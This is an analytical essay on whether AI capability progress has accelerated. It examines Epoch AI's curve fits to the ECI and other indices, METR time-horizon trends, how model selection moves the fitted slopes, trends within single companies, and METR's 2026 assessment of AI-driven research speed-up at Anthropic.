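Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) makes a broader comparison. It fits eight curves to four measures of ability and tests how well each curve predicts the scores of models left out of the fit. This is a harder test than AIC or BIC, since a curve that bends to follow random scatter will usually predict badly.

The four measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability and an index from WeirdML V2. Epoch built the last two by fitting item response models to detailed results from the individual benchmarks. It used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. These were the curves, with t in years since the first model in each dataset:

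| Curve | Formula or rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant speed |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a change in slope, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines if BIC is lower | A possible bend |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speed rises by the same amount each year |
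| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × exp(ct) | Speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who receives new data over time. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error (root mean square) on models released within six months after the cut-off. Epoch chose this window in advance as a compromise between a useful forecasting distance and the short history available.

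Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The conclusion held for all four ways Epoch prepared the data.

On WeirdML V2, by contrast, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's unusual rules may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these. But the index covers only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the statistical test had little power and could easily have missed a real change.

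The researchers also tested how stable the rankings were by removing one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions of the data, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. On each of the three measures that sped up, several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study supports a speed-up but not a precise growth rate.

Fitting a separate line for reasoning models relies partly on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw one, and the split became an obvious candidate only after those models had done well. Epoch also didn't allow the quadratic, log-augmented, power-law or exponential curves to slow down, so the study was better suited to finding a speed-up than a gradual slowdown.

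Epoch says "reasoning" is an imperfect label for what changed. Over the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power per answer and trained them to write out their working. The regression can't separate the effects of these changes.

Progress may also not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check automatically, such as writing a good strategy paper. The three measures that showed a speedup rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. This makes both skills easier to improve through reinforcement learning, and companies have deliberately tried to improve them.

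### The same year in METR's time horizons

The main parallel evidence comes from METR's time horizons, which are based on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the doubling time for the best models' time horizon had been about 207 days since 2019 (95% interval 166 to 240 days). For models from 2024 alone, it was 143 days. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was well above the long-run trend, by a margin that would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Still, Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in the faster trend because only seven frontier models came out in 2024 and early 2025.

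METR (2026) updated the estimates with a larger set of tasks, 228 instead of 170:

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With either the old or the new set of tasks, growth is much faster when the data start in 2024. But the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated recent doubling time by almost a fifth. It lowered the estimated time horizon of the original GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time for the whole period barely changed, partly because METR kept the old measurements for models from before 2023. METR describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more,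 and used estimates for the rest.

Analysts disagree about when the time-horizon trend changed. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the break in February or March 2024. When its author repeatedly left out random data points, the median break was in late April 2024, and 90% of the estimates fell between January 2023 and mid-May 2024. The author then fit separate lines to models with and without built-in reasoning, and took the result as good evidence that reasoning caused the change. As with the ECI, fitting one line with a bend puts the change before September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, while fitting separate lines makes September look like a natural date for it.

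Gains measured in minutes can also misstate gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. It found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between late 2023 and late 2024, when the trend seems to change.

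This doesn't make the speed-up an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, as the ECI does. Once rescaled for comparison, these estimates were almost identical to the time horizons from a method close to METR's. METR's curve is therefore a good guide to how ability changed, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The time horizon and the ECI use different tests, so a speed-up in both is more convincing than a speed-up in one. But they measure many of the same models, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a single measurement flaw could affect both.

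At least one analysis of METR's data suggests a slowdown instead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Growth on this curve was fastest in June 2025 and then began to slow. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But this comparison is biased towards the S-curve, because the errors are measured in minutes and the few longest horizons dominate them. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a doubling from 2 minutes to 4 the same weight as a doubling from 2 hours to 4.

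Ge and colleagues also proposed a version that multiplies one S-curve for base models by another for reasoning. If reasoning took over just as base models levelled off, the product could look exponential for a while and then flatten. They presented this as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were.

The simple S-curve has already failed, because models have passed its predicted ceiling. An S-curve reaches half its maximum when growth is fastest. With the fastest growth in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes, the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 289 minutes with the old tasks and 320 with the new ones. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above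 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such ceilings are hard to estimate because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and small differences in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

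## How the result depends on which models are counted

Nearly every slope so far comes from a line fitted to 10 to 20 models. Epoch AI's September 2026 table has scores for more than 200 models, but its trend lines use only 23 of them, 13 for reasoning models and 10 for non-reasoning models. With so few points, a single model can change the result. Most reasonable choices of models still give evidence of a speed-up, but the estimate of its size varies a lot. Depending on which models are counted, the same table can show reasoning models improving 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, or nearly three times as fast.

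### What the record rule selects

The slope of a least-squares line is

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is a model's release date, y is its score, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages over all models in the fit. A model released near the average date hardly affects the slope, whatever it scores, because t − t̄ is close to zero. The earliest and latest models have the most influence.

The slope of the reasoning line changes little when any one of its 13 models is removed, staying between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year. The models cover 21 months fairly evenly.

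A rough calculation gives the size of the bias towards lucky scores. Suppose two models are equally capable and each score has a typical random error of 1.5 points, which is about what Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 implies. The higher score will be 0.8 points too high on average. With five such models, the highest score will be 1.7 points too high on average. A constant error would only shift the line upwards, but the number of models with similar top scores has grown. No other model scored close to GPT-4 when it came out, whereas four models released between April and July 2026 scored within 1.5 points of each other. If the error grew from zero to 1.7 points over three years, it would add about 0.6 points a year to the slope, which is small compared with the slope of 14 points a year.

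Tiny differences can decide which models are counted, because Epoch AI treats any increase as a new record, even one well inside the error bars. In its analysis of leading models through June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, so Fable 5 set no record. By September, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, which made Fable 5 the last point on the reasoning line. This hardly changed the line, because Fable 5 was already close to it. It mattered more that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo fell 0.2 points short of GPT-4's record, because this left the list with no new model between March 2023 and the end of February 2024.

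The number of points also depends on how often companies release models. In the September table, only one model set an overall record in 2023, but seven did in 2025. A company that releases each small improvement separately adds more points to the fit than one that combines them into a single release, so periods with frequent releases have more influence on the fit.

Including unreleased models can also change the result. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, METR's figure for the benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

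### Four ways to prepare the data

For its April 2026 study of eight curves, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to see whether the choice affected its conclusions:

| Preparation | What goes into the fit | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | Each model that beat every earlier one | Small, cheap models would drag the trend down |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | A minor variant can take a record by a narrow margin |
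| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Periods with many releases count for too much |
| Daily interpolated | Straight lines between one record and the next, read off each day | More frequent releases can look like faster progress |

A hypothetical example illustrates the last problem. Suppose companies' best internal models improve by a steady 12 points a year. If companies release a model once a year, the best public score stays flat between releases and is on average 6 points behind the internal models. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a point. The daily maximum therefore rises 5.5 points more than the internal models do during the switch, so progress appears to speed up even though the internal models are improving at the same rate. Interpolation avoids this because a straight line between two releases has the right slope whether they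 are a month or a year apart.

The named releases have a different weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a minor variant. Five of the 13 reasoning record-setters are OpenAI's higher-effort "Pro" versions, such as GPT-5 Pro, and one is a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex.

Epoch's main conclusions held for all four preparations. Three of them are easy to apply to the September scores:

| Preparation | Non-reasoning slope (points a year) | Reasoning slope | Ratio |
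|---|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Daily maximum | 5.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Daily interpolated | 5.7 | 13.9 | 2.4 |

Both daily methods make the contrast larger because they count each of the 352 days after GPT-4 without a new record, while the record-setter method has only one point at each end of that period. But the daily values add no information. All 717 values in the non-reasoning series are calculated from the same ten scores, so treating them as separate observations would make the slope seem far more certain than it is.

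GPT-4 is in all four versions of the data because it is both a record-setter and a main numbered release. The agreement between the versions is therefore weak evidence about how much the result depends on GPT-4.

### The line without GPT-4

Nine of the ten non-reasoning record-setters came out between February 2024 and February 2025. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the first of them. These are the steps of the fit with and without GPT-4, with time in years:

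| Step | All ten models | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average release date | 9 July 2024 | 1 September 2024 |
| Average score | 131.47 | 132.05 |
| Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) | 19.28 | 11.53 |
| Σ(t − t̄)² | 3.01 | 1.07 |
| Slope (points a year) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning slope of 14.2 divided by this slope | 2.2 | 1.3 |

GPT-4 came out 1.32 years before the average date. The square of 1.32 is about 1.75, which is 58% of the total of 3.01 in the fourth row. No other model has nearly as much influence, and removing any one of the other nine leaves the slope between 5.8 and 6.4.

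Deleting GPT-4 from the list of records overcorrects slightly, though, because other models would have set records in its place. Removing it from the full table and picking the records again adds two models to the list, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The slope is then 9.5 points a year and the ratio is 1.5.

GPT-4's score is also uncertain. The June 2023 version scored 121.9, more than 4 points lower than the March version, though the gap may be partly noise. Giving the March model the June score and leaving the other nine unchanged produces a slope of 8.3 and a ratio of 1.7.

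There is a good case for keeping GPT-4, however, because dropping it removes most of a year in which the best score barely moved. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days, and Epoch AI puts the typical lead since GPT-4 at about seven weeks. Progress on METR's software tasks had a similar lull. In a table of METR's results that Epoch AI published, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes. The best time horizon had risen to only 8.6 minutes by April 2024, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024.

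The nine-model line, which rises 11 points a year, also doesn't fit 2023. It passes within a point of all nine models, but extending it back to March 2023 gives GPT-4 a score of 116. GPT-4 actually scored 126, and the lower end of its 90% interval is 121.

The 2.2 ratio compares reasoning models with an average of a slow 2023 and a faster 2024, and it is the better guide to how much progress has sped up since GPT-4. For how much faster reasoning models improve than the models just before them, the better guide is the 1.3 ratio, which uses only the non-reasoning models of the year to February 2025. Even 1.3 may be too high, because the intervals for the early models extend further down than up. If Claude 3 Opus, the first of the nine non-reasoning models, were at the bottom of its interval, their slope would rise to nearly 13.

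The jump between the two lines hardly depends on whether GPT-4 is counted. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the ten-model line and 4.9 points above the nine-model line.

### Where the series starts

If progress has sped up, the average slope depends on how much of the earlier, slower period it includes. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with models from before 2023 included, which added about 100 benchmark scores. The overall slope fell from 0.55 to 0.42 Rosetta units a year (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.46), or from 13 to 10 ECI points. The estimated speed-up in 2024 also fell, to a factor of about 1.7.

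Extended three years ahead, the longer series predicts an ability of about 3.8 units, compared with about 4.5 for the shorter one. At 0.55 units a year, the gap is more than a year of progress. In the paper's test of a forecast made in September 2024, the longer series underestimated ability over the following year by even more than the shorter one did.

The interval around 0.42 is narrower than the one around 0.55, even though the longer series behind it includes early scores that are much less reliable. This is probably because a longer series gives a more precise slope estimate and the usual formula treats every score as exact. The early scores are less reliable because there are only a handful of models from 2019 to 2022, and the benchmarks of that time overlap little with later ones. On the longer series, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5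 about 1 unit, although many people found the first step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many strong releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, but also that the early estimates may be wrong.

Epoch AI has used different start dates in different analyses. Its study of the April 2024 break goes back only to December 2021 because the data contained just two models from 2019 and 2020. To include enough early models, Epoch AI lowered the minimum number of benchmark scores per model from four to three, although every record-setter still had at least four. The extra data barely changed the rankings. The biggest move was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th place to 102nd.

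The September 2026 lines use only models from 2023 onwards and start the non-reasoning series at GPT-4, which Epoch AI judges to be the first truly frontier model in the standard data. A mechanical rule would have started the series 18 days earlier with Meta's LLaMA-65B, which scored 109.7. Including that one model would have raised the slope from 6.4 to 9.8. Epoch was right to leave it out, because LLaMA-65B was well behind the best models at the time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.6 in the earlier analysis.

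The slow early period looks better supported if the series starts with GPT-3.5. Adding GPT-3.5 to the ten September scores gives a slope of 5.9 points a year, and leaving out GPT-4 then raises the slope only to 6.3. The two tables come from different versions of the index, but their scores for GPT-4 differ by only 0.4 points. GPT-3.5 then has most of the influence that GPT-4 had before, and the 90% interval for its score runs from 104 to 122.

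### Sorting models by type

Epoch AI sorts models into reasoning and non-reasoning mostly by release date, with GPT-4.5 as the dividing line and seven earlier exceptions. These exceptions make the two groups overlap for five and a half months, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The table allows a direct comparison only in this period, and reasoning models did not improve faster in it. The best reasoning score rose by 6.0 points, from 136.6 to 142.7, while the best non-reasoning score rose by 7.6, from 130.0 to 137.6. The period is short and the intervals are several points wide, so this is weak evidence about the long-run slopes. It does suggest that the two groups at first differed most clearly in the level of their scores.

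Comparisons between closely related models also suggest a jump in level, and they don't depend on a fitted line. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, the model it was built on, which was released a month earlier. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day, and the "Thinking" version scored 5.7 points higher than the "Instruct" one. The gain was much smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose thinking version scored only 1 point higher than the ordinary version from the month before.

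Five of the ten non-reasoning record-setters came out during the overlap and never led the whole index. Including them reduces the difference between the two slopes. If Epoch had used only overall records, the non-reasoning line would have ended with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and risen by 2.3 points a year, about a sixth of the reasoning slope. That figure is even more sensitive to individual models than 6.4 is. Without GPT-4, the four remaining models cover less than four months and rise by 11.5 points a year.

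The rule also stops the non-reasoning line early, because companies went on releasing non-reasoning models after GPT-4.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, four months before a separate version called Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, which is 3 points above GPT-4.5, so it would have extended the non-reasoning line. With Kimi K2 added, the slope is 7.0 points a year if GPT-4 is included and 10.4 if it is excluded. The nine-model line, fitted to models up to February 2025, predicts a score of 141.3 for Kimi K2's release date, less than a point too high. One model is limited evidence, but non-reasoning models seem to have kept up their faster pace for at least a few months after the series ends.

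Many newer models are hard to assign to either type, because developers now often sell one model that can answer with or without extended reasoning. Epoch AI's data include runs of Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking switched off and runs with a large thinking allowance, but the index gives the model a single score.

### What resampling and leave-one-out tests can show

Epoch AI used 500 resampled versions of the scores to show how far errors in the scores could move the slopes of its September lines. GPT-4 is the starting point of the non-reasoning line in every version, so the resulting interval doesn't show how that line's slope would change if GPT-4 were left out.

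In its study of the April 2024 break, Epoch AI resampled the 149 models with replacement and picked the record-setters again each time. A given model is missing from a sample with probability (1 − 1/149)^149, or about 37%, so more than a third of the samples don't include GPT-4. Some also lack GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Opus. This variation helps explain why the 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The whole interval is above 1, which is better evidence for a speed-up than any single refit.

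In the leave-one-out tests of its April 2026 study, Epoch AI counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of trials. With 20 or fewer models, one trial is enough, so a curve can qualify because of a single influential model. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test.

Removing one model at a time can also miss that a result depends on two models together. When the trend line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-3.5, leaving out GPT-4 changes the slope by less than half a point, but leaving out both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raises it from 5.9 to 10.8.

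Neither method can correct an error that affects many models at once. If the benchmarks understate the ability of most models from 2023, every resample of those results is likely to understate it too. Additional benchmark results for GPT-4 and its 2023 rivals would help more than further resampling.

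## Trends within single companies

A pooled trend line follows whichever company is ahead. For reasoning models this has mostly been OpenAI, so Epoch's reasoning line is nearly a trend line for OpenAI alone. Anthropic's scores, by contrast, rose at a fairly steady pace through 2024 and most of 2025, then began rising faster. The timing matters because a change that reached the whole industry at once should appear in every company's scores at about the same date.

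### One speed-up each

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed this out in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024. In the pooled data, the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Splitting the data by company shows that the doubling comes from OpenAI's models. OpenAI led for so long in that period that its own trend was almost the same as the pooled trend. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but show one of similar size in late 2025, with a roughly straight line on either side of it.

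A common explanation, which nostalgebraist disputes, is that reasoning models caused the first break and that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, caused the second by speeding up AI research. If agents had doubled the pace again, the frontier would now be advancing at four times its original pace, and it isn't. Instead, two companies each doubled their pace once. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning sped up both, with the effect coming a year later at Anthropic.

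### What the public scores show

Epoch AI's September 2026 table is enough for a rough check. The slopes below are the gain between two models divided by the years between their releases:

| Company | From | To | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 25.1 | 16 |
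| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 14.8 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 10.2 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 18.0 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 17.5 | 20 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 10.0 | 11 |

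As nostalgebraist says, Anthropic's pace stayed about the same until August 2025 and then rose. But this break looks less like OpenAI's than nostalgebraist suggests. OpenAI's slope rose about eightfold, not counting the 7.6 points it gained in the five weeks between GPT-4o's August 2024 version and o1-mini. GPT-4's unusually high score explains some of this increase. If its true score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, OpenAI's early slope would be about 6 points a year, and the later slope would still be more than 2.5 times as steep.

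Slopes based on two points are crude because they ignore every model in between and any error in either score affects the result. Anthropic's recent slope would be 16 points a year if Opus 4.1 were at the top of its 90% interval and Fable 5 at the bottom, and 28 if the reverse were true. The same calculation gives 5 to 20 points a year for the earliest Anthropic period, so the two ranges overlap. Opus 4.1 was also chosen as the turning point after looking at the scores, which tends to exaggerate any change in slope.

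Least-squares lines through the models that set a new high score for their company use more of the data. OpenAI's slopes are 2 and 14 points a year. Anthropic's slope is 12.5 up to Opus 4.1 and 18.8 after that, a ratio of 1.5. Much of this increase depends on Fable 5, which scored nearly 5 points more than Opus 4.8 had twelve days earlier. Without Fable 5, the recent slope is 16.7 and the ratio is 1.3. Public scores therefore show Anthropic's late-2025 speed-up, but a doubling of the rate is at the high end of what they support.

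Google's scores rose fastest in the period ending in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, before Anthropic's break, and the pace then fell by almost half. It is hard to judge whether Google's progress had sped up in 2024, because the only Gemini model in the table from before May 2024 is the mid-sized Gemini 1.0 Pro. Several of Google's 2026 entries come from its cheaper Flash line, which may make the recent slowdown look worse than it is.

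OpenAI had the clearest break in trend in 2024, but its rivals, taken together, also sped up within months. Without OpenAI's models, the best scores rose by 10 points a year from Claude 2 to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 16 points from September 2024 to September 2025. Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the faster rise.

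### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the ECI, usually called AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. According to the methodology notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch's public data. The two sets of tests have few models in common, so the link between the scales is weak. An AECI score can't be read as an ECI score, and a slope of 20 may not mean the same rate of progress on both scales. Ratios of slopes are safer to compare. Like Epoch, Anthropic looks for a speed-up by fitting a piecewise linear trend.

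The first sign of a change was Claude Mythos Preview, a model above the Opus class that Anthropic announced in spring 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released soon after, was only 1 point above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic crediting the gains to human research rather than help from AI.

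At first it was unclear whether the jump would appear on scales other than Anthropic's. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public index. But those estimates seem to have relied on Anthropic's AECI scores, so they provided little independent evidence.

Anthropic's later statements moved towards describing a lasting speed-up. In August 2026, it publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report was less firm, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied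 a 1.97-fold speed-up.

### METR's review

METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to the end of October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which covers only well-specified tasks, is that progress is about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

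Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. The result, like the pooled trends, therefore depends more on the analyst's choices than on noise in the scores. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

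The difference nostalgebraist describes between companies could also explain part of the gap. On Epoch's public table, the pooled frontier rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the autumn of 2025, and Anthropic's frontier rose by about 13. A recent pace looks less remarkable against the faster pooled rate, but this explains only some of the drop from 1.9 to 1.4.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had seen internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, along with benchmark scores for internal models. The report also notes that much of the redacted evidence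 had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can check the slope from the published graph, but not METR's reasons for thinking it changed.

### A jump or a faster climb

A larger model can raise scores once without making later progress any faster, and a line fitted to the period around such a jump will still look steeper. Take Anthropic's old slope of 13.6 points a year and suppose that nothing changed except a one-off gain of 5.8 points halfway through the year. If releases are evenly spaced, a least-squares line through that year steepens by

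1.5 × 5.8 = 8.7 points a year

The fitted slope is then 22.3, or 1.6 times the old one, with no lasting speed-up at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, allows that someone looking only at released models could fairly see a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. An earlier estimate, from one of Anthropic's model reports, was about 1.7. It rose to 1.9 with the addition of unreleased models, which came after Mythos Preview and kept improving faster than the old trend. A one-time jump does not explain these latest points well.

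A jump combined with a smaller speed-up also fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph several times with different models on it. One version has no trend lines, so that readers can judge the points themselves. Others show only public models, only Opus models, or only the largest class available at each date (Opus, then Mythos).

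When dprkay fitted a trend with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Improvements made with the help of a new model take time to reach the next one, so dprkay also fitted a version in which the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. Both fits suggest that progress has sped up, but by less than METR's single figure of 1.9 implies.

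Without the Mythos models, the recent line rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models alone. The two lines can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be rising faster because they are catching up, since Anthropic can train them on a Mythos model's outputs. But dprkay considers this only a partial explanation, because Opus 5.5 and one of the unreleased models are already close to the Mythos line.

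dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times. dprkay also acknowledges that the error bars are wide enough that the apparent bend could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### Coding agents

METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR calls this judgement very uncertain. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial change in late 2025. The measured ratio is 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a set of forecasts from the AI Futures Project.

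Anthropic's programmers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

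Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress, because progress also needs computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour would be needed. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter about equally, algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour. Effective labour would then have to rise to four to nine times its previous level. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

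Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which would be enough to double the pace of overall progress. On the same assumptions, a twofold gain would speed up overall progress by only 20% to 30%, because the square root of 2 is 1.4. The code counts therefore support some effect from agents, but the case for a doubling depends on staff's impressions of their own productivity and on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

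### A larger class of model

The jump at Mythos Preview is the best evidence for this explanation. Anthropic's middle-sized models, the Sonnet line, allow a comparison without the top class. On Epoch's public table, Sonnet models gained 13 points a year from June 2024 to September 2025 and 12 points a year from then to Sonnet 5 in June 2026, so they did not speed up. Opus models sped up from 12.5 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.1 to nearly 18 between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.

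If agents were producing better algorithms in general, Sonnet models should have benefited too. They may have benefited less because Anthropic gave priority to its largest models. This is also not a strong test, because errors in the scores could raise the recent Sonnet slope to about 17, and the Sonnet name is a poor guide to how much compute each model used.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. That counts against the simple explanation that Anthropic just built bigger models, but dprkay points out that it may not exclude a one-off jump. Training compute could have been on trend for Mythos Preview and below trend for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, the cheaper models around it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the Mythos models could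 be exceptions.

### Reinforcement learning arriving late

OpenAI's models show how much reinforcement learning can raise ability scores. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A company that adopted it on a large scale a year after OpenAI could expect its own scores to rise steeply then.

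Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, so reasoning models alone don't explain a break in late 2025. That model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points more than the model before it, but Anthropic's best score rose by only 2.6 points over the next five months. For nostalgebraist's account to work, Anthropic must have started with a modest amount of reinforcement learning and scaled it up only later that year. This is plausible, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total.

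Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes the recent speed-up partly to AI labour and partly to progress becoming easier, citing reinforcement learning as an example. An Anthropic researcher whom METR quotes as "L" favours a factor unrelated to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted it. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

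### What would separate the explanations

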